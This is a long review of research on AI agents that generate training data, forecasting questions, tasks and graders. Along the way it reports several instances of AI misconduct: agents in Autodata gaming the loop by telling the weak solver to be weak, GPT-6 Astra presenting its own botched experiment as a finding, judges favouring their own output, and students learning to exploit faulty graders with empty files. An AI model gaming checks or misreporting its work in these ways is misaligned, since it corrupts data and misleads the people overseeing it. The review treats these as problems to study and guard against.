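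The researchers began with 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. Agents with web access used them to draft 14,073 questions, with precise rules for deciding each outcome. Other agents rated the questions for quality, clarity and how easily they could be settled, and only those with the highest ratings passed. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, all about events due by the end of 2025. In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 helped settle disagreements.

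An expert forecaster then checked a random 100 of the outcomes by hand. The agents had given the wrong yes-or-no answer to two questions and had answered two others that had no valid answer. In all, the expert thought that three of the 100 questions should be annulled. From these counts the researchers estimate that

- 4.9 per cent of outcomes were wrong (95 per cent interval: 1.6 to 9.8)
- 3.9 per cent of questions needed annulling (95 per cent interval: 1.1 to 8.4)

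About 8 per cent of human-written questions on Metaculus have needed annulling. In a separate, less favourable review, expert forecasters accepted 75.2 per cent of the 149 generated questions they looked at, rejecting 16.8 per cent as trivial or uninteresting and 8.1 per cent as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The agents were much better at finding answers than at recognising that a question had none. An estimated 58 of the 1,499 questions needed annulling, but the agents annulled only 5. Used alone, Gemini 3 Pro would have annulled none, because it tended to accept search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. The agents also struggled to establish that something obscure had not happened, such as the US Treasury adding five Venezuelan names to a sanctions list, because a lack of news reports proved little and they had trouble using searchable databases.

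These weaknesses would matter more if the questions became training data. About 71 per cent of the outcomes were "no", and questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved to "no". A model trained on them could get a good reward by learning that institutions are slow. The questions did still distinguish between models. The ordinary Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who always gave "yes" a 29 per cent chance would score about 0.21, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179.

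Ryan Adler, who leads the question team at the forecasting company Good Judgment and is a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record), was less impressed with models as question writers. *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* (2025) describes his requests to four chatbots for questions about the war in Ukraine. ChatGPT tended to write about action by the United Nations, where Russia can veto most measures that matter. Gemini's questions could be settled only if exact casualty counts and front-line positions were available. Claude included a 50 per cent threshold for sanctions without explaining how to measure them, and many of Grok's questions could be settled only long after the fighting had ended.

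Adler writes such questions for a living and acknowledges that he has a stake in the result. He gives examples but no error rates. His criticism is compatible with Bosse and colleagues' figures because he judged the output of a single detailed prompt, whereas they gave their agents web access and discarded 89 per cent of the drafts. Their filter may also favour subjects with convenient official statistics over the messier political questions that worry Adler.

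A single question provides little information about a forecaster's skill, even when its outcome is undisputed. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70 per cent has an expected Brier score only 0.01 better than one who says 60 per cent, and luck on any one question has a far larger effect. It would take about 340 independent questions of this kind for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. News supplies thousands of questions, but a company may make only a few major strategic decisions in a decade.

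### Judging research before the results are in

Research outcomes also arrive late, and they are hard to interpret. *TastyBench* judged whether a project was a good choice by how quickly its paper gathered citations. Near-frontier models were bad at predicting which of two papers would gather citations faster. The researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure, so the result may reflect citation habits as much as the models' judgement.

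*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) relies on experts instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three AI safety research proposals for each motivating question. Four experienced researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In the test, a model has to identify which of two proposals the researchers preferred.

The researchers often disagreed with each other. Before discussion, one pair's scores predicted the other pair's preferences only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues counted only preferences held with strong confidence. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the proposals raised it to 77 per cent and left 92 comparisons.

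The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60 per cent of the comparisons. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even this score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models at general agentic work. Fable 5's score rose to 69 per cent on 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how closely each one answered it. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the experts.

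A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used very little reasoning and had no web search. Longer study might raise both scores. Agreement with experts also does not guarantee good judgement, since the experts may share a fashionable view that later results prove wrong.

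*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, in Epoch AI's tests of finished work, none of six models met the organisation's standard for its own employees on any task. Staff graded the work by hand, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

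In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited their output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A generator that makes this kind of mistake could fill a training set with false conclusions, and if it also judged the data, it would probably keep them.

### When a model filters its own data

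The formula for filtering can estimate roughly how much these judges could help. Suppose 20 per cent of a generator's research proposals are good. If a judge passes 60 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the bad ones, 27 per cent of the proposals it passes would be good. With rates of 77 and 23 per cent, the figure would be 46 per cent. These rates are based on the scores of Fable 5 and the human experts on TASTE, where the proposals in each pair were at least two points apart. Many proposals in an ordinary batch would be closer in quality, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

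Changing the prompt can make a model's repeated checks somewhat more independent. In the FutureSearch experiment, two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with a differently prompted agent on 100 or more. Agents built on the same model can still miss the same errors, so a judge from another model family, or one that has to find outside evidence, is a better second check.

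Self-preference is especially damaging when a dataset mixes human and generated examples. A judge that prefers its own output will remove good human examples and keep worse generated ones. This would raise the synthetic share and remove some of the data that protect against model collapse, even as the average score rose. Hiding the source of each example may not help if the judge favours a familiar style. It is safer to keep trusted human examples without judging them and use the judge only to choose among the generated ones.

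Developers can also pay experts to check a sample. At FutureSearch, the expert needed 13 minutes per question on average, so checking 100 questions took about 22 hours, and checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. The sample showed that the agents rarely annulled bad questions. For legal memos or research proposals, a similar sample would let the developer estimate how often the judge passes good and bad work before trusting it with the rest. The developer would need new samples during training, because the student may learn to produce bad answers that the judge accepts.

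## Can AI agents build datasets and training environments on their own?

Language models wrote the forecasting questions in OpenForesight, but people found the leaked answers and tested whether removing them helped. An agent that builds a dataset on its own must plan the set, generate examples, test them, and change its approach when the tests go badly.

Self-Instruct had no such feedback. It used the same prompt format with GPT-3 throughout, so a fault in the first thousand tasks could continue into the next fifty thousand.

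Agents also need more complicated training data than chatbots do. *Let It Flow* (2025), the report on an agent model called ROME, lists what the data must include: a task specification that a computer can execute, an environment fixed at one exact version, feedback that a program can verify, and a record of how the agent planned, acted and revised.

*What Makes Good Agentic Data?* (2026), which proposes a framework called ACE, divides agentic data into an environment, a task and an interaction, which is the record of an attempt at the task. In forward generation, a developer builds the environment, writes tasks that fit it, and then has an agent attempt them. Developers can also work in reverse, as in instruction backtranslation, where a model writes the question for an existing answer.

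This division is useful because each part can go wrong separately. A generated shopping site may crash when the agent clicks a button, the task may require refunding an order that doesn't exist, or the recorded attempt may have reached the right result by accident. Even when all the parts are sound, the task's difficulty has to suit the student.

### How Autodata chooses its questions

Most of the work in Meta's Autodata goes into getting the difficulty right. Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Autodata*, gave a main agent a source document, such as a computer science paper, and had it direct four other models:

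- The challenger writes a question about the document, with a reference answer and a rubric.
- The weak solver attempts the question. This is the student that the researchers plan to train, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters.
- The strong solver, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, attempts it too.
- The judge scores the attempts against the rubric and checks the question itself for faults.

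Kimi-K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, acted as main agent, challenger and judge.

In computer science, each solver tried a question three times. The agent kept the question only if

- the strong solver averaged at least 65 per cent
- the weak solver averaged less than 50 per cent
- the gap between them was at least 20 percentage points

Otherwise, the agent told the challenger what had gone wrong, and the challenger wrote a new question from another angle.

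A high score from the weak solver means it has little to learn from the question. A low score from the strong solver suggests that the question is unclear, the rubric is faulty or the problem is simply too hard. When Kimi-K2.6 wrote questions from a single prompt, the two solvers scored almost the same, averaging 67.7 and 69.6 per cent. On questions from the loop, they averaged 45.8 and 77.2 per cent.

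An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average. In 80 per cent of the failed rounds the question was too easy, and in 13 per cent the strong solver couldn't answer it reliably either. The agent usually started with a broad question about the paper and ended with one about a step in an algorithm or a detail of an experiment.

The rule guarantees a gap between the solvers, so a better test of the questions is how much a model learns from them. Kulikov and colleagues trained one copy of the weak solver on 1,300 questions from the loop and another on 1,300 from the single prompt. The copy trained on the loop's questions scored higher on unseen questions from both sources. On 100 questions from the loop, it scored 63.2 per cent, compared with 50.0 for the other copy and 36.6 for the weak solver without this training. On 100 single-prompt questions, the scores were 77.4, 72.7 and 63.0, in the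 same order.

However, Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions and rubrics, gave the rewards during training and graded the test. Some of the improvement may come from learning to give answers that Kimi-K2.6 scores highly.

### A small model that beat a large one at law

The legal experiment is better evidence because it used an outside test, PRBench-Legal, with rubrics written by experts. OpenAI's GPT-5 also graded the answers as a check on Kimi-K2.6's grading.

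Here, the single prompt produced questions that were too hard. The weak solver averaged 15.9 per cent, and on many questions at least four of its five attempts scored zero, which left the training algorithm almost nothing to compare. Kulikov and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed thresholds with a judge that used the pattern of scores to decide whether a question would be useful for training. The weak solver's average rose to 28.3 per cent, and its scores on any one question varied more. The gap between the solvers shrank from 56 to 41 points, whereas in computer science it had grown.

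The table gives the results on PRBench-Legal, with scores out of 100.

| Model | All questions, GPT-5 grading | Hard questions, GPT-5 grading | All questions, Kimi-K2.6 grading | Hard questions, Kimi-K2.6 grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, no extra training | 28.0 | 16.7 | 24.5 | 14.5 |
| 397 billion parameters, no extra training | 40.4 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 22.6 |
| 4 billion, trained on single-prompt questions | 37.7 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 23.3 |
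| 4 billion, trained on Autodata questions | 44.1 | 31.5 | 39.3 | 26.6 |

The small model beat one about a hundred times its size on both sets of questions and with both graders. But the large model had no extra training on legal questions, and that training would probably have raised its score too. Most of the small model's gain didn't depend on the agent. With GPT-5 grading, training on questions from the single prompt raised its score by 9.7 points, and Autodata added another 6.4.

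Some of those 6.4 points may have come from practising the test's format. The judge in the loop was given statistics on how models performed on PRBench, and its feedback cut the average question from 1,569 characters to 900, closer to the length of the short questions in the test.

Selection may also have helped. The agent produced about 2,800 accepted questions from 7,800 legal documents, while the comparison set was a random 2,800 of the 5,700 usable single-prompt questions. The judge rated about 46 per cent of those 5,700, or roughly 2,600, as having high or medium suitability for training. Training a student on only these would have shown how much of the benefit came from revising questions and how much from discarding bad ones.

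The gains in mathematics and physics were small. Autodata wrote harder versions of problems from an existing synthetic collection. On an outside benchmark of 2,113 problems, the small model's accuracy rose from 50.4 to 51.5 per cent after training on the new problems, and to 51.1 after training on the old ones. The new problems led to about eight more correct answers than the old ones. Training on both sets gave 51.2 per cent, despite doubling the data.

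Training also shortened the student model's reasoning. Previously, the model often reached its 65,536-token limit before it finished reasoning. On one set of test problems, about 55 per cent of the answers that changed from wrong to right did so because the trained model finished within the limit.

### Improving the agent that makes the data

Kulikov and colleagues also had an agent rewrite the prompts that direct Autodata. The agent read records of failed questions, diagnosed the failures, edited the prompts and tested the new version on other papers. Over 233 rounds, the share of generated questions that separated the two solvers rose from 62.1 to 79.6 per cent.

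Some of the agent's edits were sensible routine fixes, such as requiring a strict format for rubrics. Another edit stopped the background text from giving away the paper's solution. The agent also removed penalties for mistakes from the rubrics, because they had often been applied wrongly and lowered the strong solver's scores.

A higher pass rate saves computing power, but it doesn't show that students learn more from the questions. One of the edits required each question to test something specific to its paper. Kulikov and colleagues separately found that some questions depended too heavily on particular experimental figures. A large model may do better on those questions because it remembers more papers, and a student gains little from learning one paper's error rate.

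Agents also cheated, in some cases by changing the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak. This produces the required gap without improving the question. In response, the researchers gave the agents less freedom.

### Turning failures into new tasks

Developers usually choose an agent's next training tasks by reading through its failures. *AutoSynthData* (Esakkiraja, 2026) presents a system from ServiceNow, a business software company, that does some of this work. According to SnipVote's *ServiceNow CoreAI builds AutoSynthData to turn agent failures into training tasks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, the system combines an agent's failures with a stronger teacher's successful runs to create new tasks with graders, set in the same business software. The logic resembles Autodata's rule, in that the teacher's success shows that the original task is possible and the agent's failure shows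 that there is something to learn.

Can a model make these decisions about its own training, without a teacher? Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Trainee to Trainer*, tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a puzzle. Several robots must cross a grid to their own goals without colliding or falling into holes. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus and the University of Cambridge, built a program that generates such puzzles according to three settings for each grid size:

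- the share of training puzzles with that size
- the share of cells that are holes
- the share of puzzles in which some robot has to wait for another

Each round of training used 4,000 puzzles with two robots. After a round, the model read a breakdown of its mistakes on a fixed set of validation puzzles and chose the settings for the next round. The researchers then tested it on puzzles with three, four and five robots. The table gives the percentage of puzzles for which each version found a valid solution.

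| How the training settings were chosen | Three robots | Four robots | Five robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| At random, then kept fixed | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| By the original, untrained model | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| By the model in training | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |
| By the model in training, with full details of the training algorithm | 38.8 | 24.8 | 14.2 |

The model's choices were sensible. It set the largest grids at only 5 per cent of the puzzles, then 3 per cent, because it wasn't yet learning much from them, and shifted some practice to grids it could nearly solve. The untrained model at first left out all the larger grids, so training on the puzzles seems to have made the model better at choosing what to practise.

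But this ability was fragile. When the researchers gave the model more information about the training algorithm (last row), it chose settings that worked worse than random ones. They also tried six combinations of background information and picked the best one by its score on the test puzzles, so the top scores are probably a little too high.

The trained model beat four much larger ones, including Kimi-K2.5, which solved 46.2 per cent of the three-robot puzzles. The larger models had no special training for the puzzles, and they weren't designing training for other models. The experiment didn't include a person choosing the settings, so it can't show whether the model chooses them as well as an expert would.

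An agent can also make decisions about a dataset as a whole. Autodata improves one question at a time, and Kulikov and colleagues leave checks on the whole set, such as its variety, for later work. In *Know What You Don't Know* (2026), a "designer" agent decides which kinds of interaction to cover and how many examples to allot to each. A planner turns these choices into feasible tasks, and other agents generate, attempt and check them. When the raw data are fixed, an agent can instead rewrite the program that filters and edits them, guided by the trained model's failures.

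### Simulated businesses

Companies have good business records but often can't share them, for commercial and legal reasons. A model could write imitation records, but these might contain errors, such as a passenger booked on a flight that doesn't exist or an order refunded twice.

*Synthesis Through Simulation* (Ghosh, 2026) avoids this by having an agent work inside a simulated business. To create an airline booking, for example, the agent has to use the airline's booking function, which rejects anything against the rules. Every resulting record is therefore valid, and the agent satisfied all the constraints in all ten simulated environments without seeing how the databases were organised. Agents that could see the database structure failed in 82 per cent of their runs in the airline environment, where the steps depend closely on each other. Statistical methods for imitating tables need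 real records to start from, so they couldn't handle seven of the environments at all.

Valid records can still be unrealistic. The agent's records averaged 0.88 for marginal fidelity, which compares the distribution of values one column at a time, so it can miss unrealistic relationships between columns. For example, a set of bookings could have realistic prices and distances even if short flights cost more than long ones.

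Agents also can't use a simulation to learn facts that its designers left out, which is another case of the information limit on closed loops. *SynthCorp* (2026) describes simulated companies for testing agents that search and analyse business data. The designers write the effects of discounts and bad weather into the simulation, and the agent's task is to find them. An agent could learn how to search a large database this way, but not how real customers respond to a discount.

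*WorkFactory* (Dai, 2026) generated 112,686 professional tasks in 612 occupations. The main difficulty was giving each task the information needed to complete it. For instance, a model might write a task that asks for a summary of a firm's foreign sales but leave out the exchange rates. WorkFactory first maps which facts each task needs and which files will contain them. It then has an agent try the task, and repairs the materials if something is missing.

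Training on a teacher model's attempts at these tasks raised one Qwen model from 879 to 1,565 on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional work that uses Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means the trained model would win about 98 per cent of comparisons with the original. Much of the gain could come from distillation from the teacher, although Dai also found that the planning and repair steps improved the results.

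### Synthetic machine-learning research

The tasks in Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), *ML-AutoResearch*, are small machine-learning research projects. GPT-5 proposed 1,000 topics and, for each one, described a problem and named a dataset. The pipeline then searched Hugging Face, a public library of models and datasets, for the closest match to that dataset. GPT-5 also wrote the starter code and the script that scores solutions.

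A test run then checked whether everything worked. If it failed, GPT-5 chose at random between repairing the code using the error messages and rewriting it from scratch. With repair alone, GPT-5 tended to get stuck on a badly designed program, while restarting every time threw away good work. Of the 1,000 topics, 914 had a suitable dataset and 555 became working tasks.

The researchers collected about 34,000 of GPT-5's attempts and trained smaller models on the better half. On MLGym, a set of machine-learning tasks, the combined score rose by 5.7 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 9.1 per cent for an 8-billion one and 5.9 per cent for a 14-billion one. On the MLAgentBench benchmark, the largest model's score rose from 0.126 to 0.420. The 8-billion model's score rose from 0.044 to 0.215, but with a standard deviation of 0.212 across three evaluation runs, so the size of the gain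 is very uncertain.

The two larger students also improved when trained on attempts by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of by GPT-5. The teacher therefore doesn't need to be a leading model, though the Qwen model was more than twice the size of the largest student.

### Tasks that nobody can solve

GPT-5 never produced a valid solution to 72 of its own 555 tasks, and it never improved on the starter code in another 123. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that some tasks are at the limit of GPT-5's ability. Some of these tasks may be that hard, but others may be broken, since the test run showed only that the code could run and return a number, not that the task made sense.

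More attempts can't establish whether a task is broken or only very hard. Even 256 failures in a row would show only that the model's success rate is probably below about 1.2 per cent. A developer might drop such tasks anyway, because the model would learn little from them, but that would remove the hard tasks along with the broken ones.

Crawford, a speaker at a 2026 AI Engineer conference, made a similar point. In his comparison, agents succeeded less often on the tasks that passed review than on the rejected ones, and needed twice as many tool calls. He cautioned that a low success rate doesn't by itself make a task good, since agents may fail for reasons unrelated to their ability. A person or another agent has to check why the attempts failed.

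Showing that a task is possible is easier than showing that it is impossible. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), which covers 500 generated websites, measures the share of tasks that at least one sequence of actions can complete. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a more reliable method for problems such as scheduling. A conventional solver program computes the answer before the task enters the collection, so the task is certain to be solvable and the answer is certain to be correct. The method only works for problems that such a program can solve, which rules out most legal and office work.

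Developers can also generate extra tasks and discard the failures. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares four ways of generating training environments, each of which needed 194 to 210 task folders to get 100 that passed verification. Each set of 100 took 2.3 million to 2.9 million tokens, or fewer than 30,000 per usable environment. That is few enough to make discarding about half of the output practical, provided that the verification is right.

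### Graders that make mistakes

A model that writes a grader has to anticipate every solution to the task, not just find one. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines how well agents write graders. It describes a grader that rejected a permitted query that changed nothing in the database, because the agent had left the query tool off the list of allowed tools. Other graders catch ordinary mistakes but still pass solutions that exploit gaps in their checks.

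When a grader wrongly rejects a good attempt, that attempt is wasted, and the student can learn that only one approach is acceptable. Wrongly passing a bad attempt is usually worse in reinforcement learning. Suppose 5 of 100 tasks have a grader that passes an empty file, and the student solves 20 per cent of the other 95 correctly. Once the student learns to submit empty files on the 5 faulty tasks, those tasks supply 5 of every 24 rewards, about 21 per cent. The student then has a strong incentive to try empty files on every task.

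Testing a grader on one correct solution and a few obvious mistakes would miss both problems. *VerifierBench* therefore argues for testing graders on several different valid solutions and on deliberate attempts to fool them. An agent could generate these tests too, preferably using a different model from the one that wrote the grader.

### Too many similar tasks

An agent that has learned to cancel an order on one shopping site may gain almost nothing from cancelling a thousand more.

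*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Toshev, 2026) measured how much variety helps by training 849 models of four sizes on synthetic tasks, changing the variety of tools, databases and tasks separately. As the amount of data grew, adding new tools and databases became more useful than adding more tasks. More complex data also helped more in larger datasets.

Many collections have far more tasks than environments. *EnvSched* (2026) lists several, including EnvFactory, with 85 environments and 953 tasks (about 11 per environment), and EnvScaler, with 191 environments and about 7,000 task scenarios (about 37 per environment). Agent World Model has 1,000 environments, but even a large collection can have little variety if one model builds every environment and keeps repeating the same kind, such as a shop.

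Test environments that resemble the training environments can also inflate a student's score, because the student can do well by memorizing page layouts. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* guards against this by testing on 75 separate websites that share no page templates or task constraints with the training sites.

### What people still supply

All of these systems depend on materials that the agent didn't make. The table lists the main ones.

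| System | What models generated | What came from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Autodata | Questions, reference answers and rubrics | Source documents, rules for the loop and a strong solver |
| AutoSynthData | Tasks and graders | Business software and a stronger teacher |
| Synthesis Through Simulation | Business records | Simulated businesses with rules |
| WorkFactory | Professional tasks and their materials | A teacher to demonstrate the work |
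| ML-AutoResearch | Research tasks, starter code and scoring scripts | Public datasets, software for running the tasks and GPT-5 |
| The robot puzzle experiment | Settings for the puzzle generator | The generator, exact checks, written advice and validation puzzles |

People also chose the domain, designed the procedure, ran the training and decided what would count as success. Kulikov and colleagues don't expect removing people entirely to be desirable, because training data are so important to a model's abilities and safety. They would prefer that agents and researchers develop the data together.

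Most of the successful examples used a stronger model, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from skill at building data and how much from distillation. The clearest exception is the robot puzzles, where the model improved without a teacher, but it had an exact checker and changed only a few settings in a generator that people had written. Autodata could in principle also work without a larger model. Kulikov and colleagues point out that the weak and strong solvers can be the same model if the strong one gets more computing time or extra information. For Kalamang, the strong solver could have the grammar book while the weak one worked from memory.

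But none of the systems in the table had to start with bad source material. Autodata started from papers and court opinions written by people who knew their subjects, so the agent could treat them as reliable. If the agent started with mistranslated Kalamang sentence pairs instead, the challenger would copy a wrong translation into the reference answer and the rubric. A strong solver with access to the same pairs would repeat the mistake and score well, while a weak solver without them would score badly. The agent would keep the question because the gap between their scores would be large.

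## How can the ability to generate data be measured?

The most direct way to judge generated data is to train a student model on it and test the student on material the generator did not write.

To compare generators, researchers keep everything else the same. They give each generator the same seed data and instructions and have it produce the same number of examples. They then train a separate copy of the same student model on each generator's data, using the same recipe, and give every copy the same test. Apart from random variation in training, any difference between the copies' scores must come from the data.

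### Performance gap recovered

A gain of five points may be large on a hard test and trivial on an easy one. Researchers therefore often report the performance gap recovered, measured from the untrained student's score instead of a weak teacher's:

performance gap recovered = (trained student − untrained student) / (reference model − untrained student)

Suppose the student scores 20 before training and 35 afterwards, and the reference model scores 50. Training closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so the performance gap recovered is 50 per cent. A negative result means the student scored lower after training on the data.

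The result depends on the reference model's score. If the reference model had scored 80, the same student would have recovered only 25 per cent of the gap. Chance also affects the result more when the gap is narrow. When the gap is only 4 points, a one-point fluctuation in the student's score moves the result by 25 percentage points.

The choice of starting point matters just as much when poor data already exist. Suppose a Kalamang student scores 30 after training on the raw sentence pairs and 35 after training on pairs that a generator has repaired. The repaired pairs recover 50 per cent of the gap if it is measured from the untrained student's score of 20, but 25 per cent if it is measured from 30. If ordinary filtering alone would have raised the score to 34, the generator contributes about 6 per cent of the remaining gap.

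### AgoraBench

The first broad comparison of this kind was AgoraBench, which Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, published in December 2024. They tested six generators on three tasks:

- writing new questions and answers, with a few good examples as a model
- writing answers to existing questions
- improving existing examples, such as question-and-answer pairs from the web

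Each generator did all three tasks for mathematics, code and instruction following, and produced 10,000 examples each time. Every student started as Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta. The reference was Meta's post-trained version of the same model, which was reportedly trained on more than 10 million examples. The researchers trained 99 students, 54 for the main comparison and the rest for side experiments.

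The table gives each generator's average score on ordinary benchmarks, followed by the percentage of the performance gap that its data recovered.

| Generator | Solving problems | Writing new examples | Writing answers | Improving examples | Average of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 46.8 | 35.2 | 6.7 | 29.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 24.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4 | 25.3 | 26.9 | 5.5 | 19.2 |
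| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 75.0 | 10.1 | 24.0 | −0.2 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 69.6 | 24.9 | 21.5 | −4.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 50.2 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 5.6 | 15.9 |

GPT-4o was much better at writing new examples from good seeds than at improving existing ones. This is discouraging for domains with only poor data, although the two tasks used different seed data. The seeds for new mathematics examples came from the training sets of the same two datasets that supplied the test. The researchers also trained the student on the seeds themselves, so some of the gap recovered came from human examples. In mathematics there were 14,856 seeds, more than the number of generated examples.

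The averages also hide large differences between subjects. In mathematics, GPT-4o recovered about as much of the gap by improving examples (21.9 per cent) as by writing new ones (20.6 per cent). In code, it recovered 73.6 per cent with new examples, but the student trained on its improved examples scored below the starting point, by 8.8 per cent of the gap. That starting point was fairly high because the untrained student, unlike the trained ones, had worked examples in its prompt during the test. AgoraBench also doesn't compare students trained on improved examples with one trained on the originals, so it can't show whether the generators made the data better or worse.

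Kim and colleagues conclude that skill at solving problems does not predict skill at generating data. In code, for example, new examples from the smallest Llama model recovered 55.7 per cent of the gap, while those from the far more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 23.4 per cent. Across all 54 results, problem-solving scores explained less than a tenth of the variation. The two skills may still be related, since the two best problem solvers were also the two best generators on average. Across the six generators, the correlation between the first and last columns of the table is about 0.5, but chance would produce one at least that strong about a third of the time.

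The score also depends on how well people prompt the generator. Kim and colleagues spent more than two hours refining each of their main prompts. Prompts that one of them wrote in under ten minutes recovered about 4 percentage points less of the gap on average. Accounting for cost can also change how generators rank. In mathematics and instruction following, 50,000 new examples from GPT-4o mini trained a better student model than 10,000 from GPT-4o, for less than a third of the price.

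### Do newer models make better data?

Later comparisons use different student models and tests, so their figures are not comparable with AgoraBench's. But they suggest that choosing the most capable model is still an unreliable way to get the best training data. *MisSynth* (2025) had four OpenAI models write examples of logical fallacies in misleading claims about science, then trained the same small model on each set to classify the fallacies. GPT-5's data gave the best F1 score, 0.705. The small reasoning model o4-mini was next at 0.690, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 0.653 and the larger reasoning model o3 at 0.621.

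Capability may matter even less for simple rewriting. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared Google's Gemma models as rewriters of pretraining text. A model with 270 million parameters was too weak, but the gains levelled off at about 1 billion. In one comparison, student models trained on the 1-billion model's text averaged 15.31, compared with 14.76 for those trained on the 27-billion model's text. The pattern held for student models with 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters. With most prompts, a 12-billion model had no consistent advantage over the 1-billion one, whether the source text was good or poor.

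Rewriting a page mostly requires fluency in its language, which small models now have in English. Writing a new legal problem with a correct answer requires more than fluency, so this result probably doesn't extend to domains the generator barely knows.

### Polyglot Teachers

AgoraBench used one student, and its six generators worked mostly in English. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, April 2026) compared ten generators in Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese, and trained 240 students. Each generator wrote 10,500 examples per language, divided equally between new pairs, answers to existing prompts, and answers to prompts it had translated from English. The researchers repeated this three times to see how much the results varied.

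Their score adds the performance gap recovered to four properties of the data: the variety of the prompts, the variety of the answers, how predictable the answers are to the student's base model, and a quality rating from another model. They rescale the total so that 0 is average. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored highest at 0.73, followed by Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere with 32 billion, at 0.71. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 0.47, while Llama 3.1 with 70 billion scored 0.14. Neither a generator's size nor its scores on multilingual benchmarks significantly predicted the result.

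The best way to generate the data differed between languages. In German, writing new pairs from examples worked best. In Arabic and Indonesian, answering existing prompts or translating English ones usually worked better, perhaps because the seed examples in those languages were worse. This fits the earlier evidence that models need more outside material in languages they know less well.

Miranda and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment with three other students. Correlations between the generator rankings for different students ranged from 0.57 to 0.87, so a generator that was good for one student was usually, but not always, good for another. OLMo 3 was the second-best of 12 generators for a student built on OLMo 3 but the tenth-best for a student built on Qwen 3. A generator's score therefore partly reflects how well it suits the chosen student.

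### Agents that choose, write or collect data

When an agent builds the dataset, the test has to allow it several attempts. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Curation-Bench, in which an agent selects 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train a model that answers questions about images. The benchmark trains the model by a fixed recipe, returns its scores on eight tests, and lets the agent try again, usually ten times. The baseline is a model trained on the whole pool.

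Ten thousand randomly chosen examples recovered 37 per cent of the gap on average. Claude Code running Opus 4.7 recovered 59 per cent, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex recovered 54 per cent with GPT-5.4. The best published selection method that Kang and colleagues tried recovered 58 per cent. The agents mostly adjusted how many examples they took from each source. When the researchers required Claude Code to adapt a published method in every round, its average rose to 63 per cent and its best session reached about 73 per cent.

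In one experiment, the agent could have examples rewritten as well as choose existing ones. After ten rounds it recovered 64 per cent of the gap when a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model did the rewriting, and 48 per cent when a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model did. Even with the same agent, the result depended heavily on which model wrote the text.

These scores favour the agents somewhat, because Curation-Bench reports the best attempt in each session and the agent sees results on the same tests that determine its score. Without any skill, the best of ten random selections recovered 45 per cent, 8 points above the random average.

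*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) reduces this advantage by making the agent choose one version of the student before it sees the official result. Four agents, running Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, were given 16 hours and a training budget of $500 to write data for a fixed Qwen model. In 14 of 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, the agent improved on its first valid attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol led in science, mathematics and computer terminal use, but three different agents won the three software engineering benchmarks.

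Meng and colleagues also report that 18 of the 23 searches that continued past their best attempt ended with a worse one, and the other five equalled it. No later attempt can beat the best by definition, so the figure mainly shows that the agents didn't know when to stop, not that they failed to learn from feedback. Opus 4.8 wrote the reasoning and worked attempts for every agent, so the benchmark compares the agents' decisions about what data to make more than their ability to write the data.

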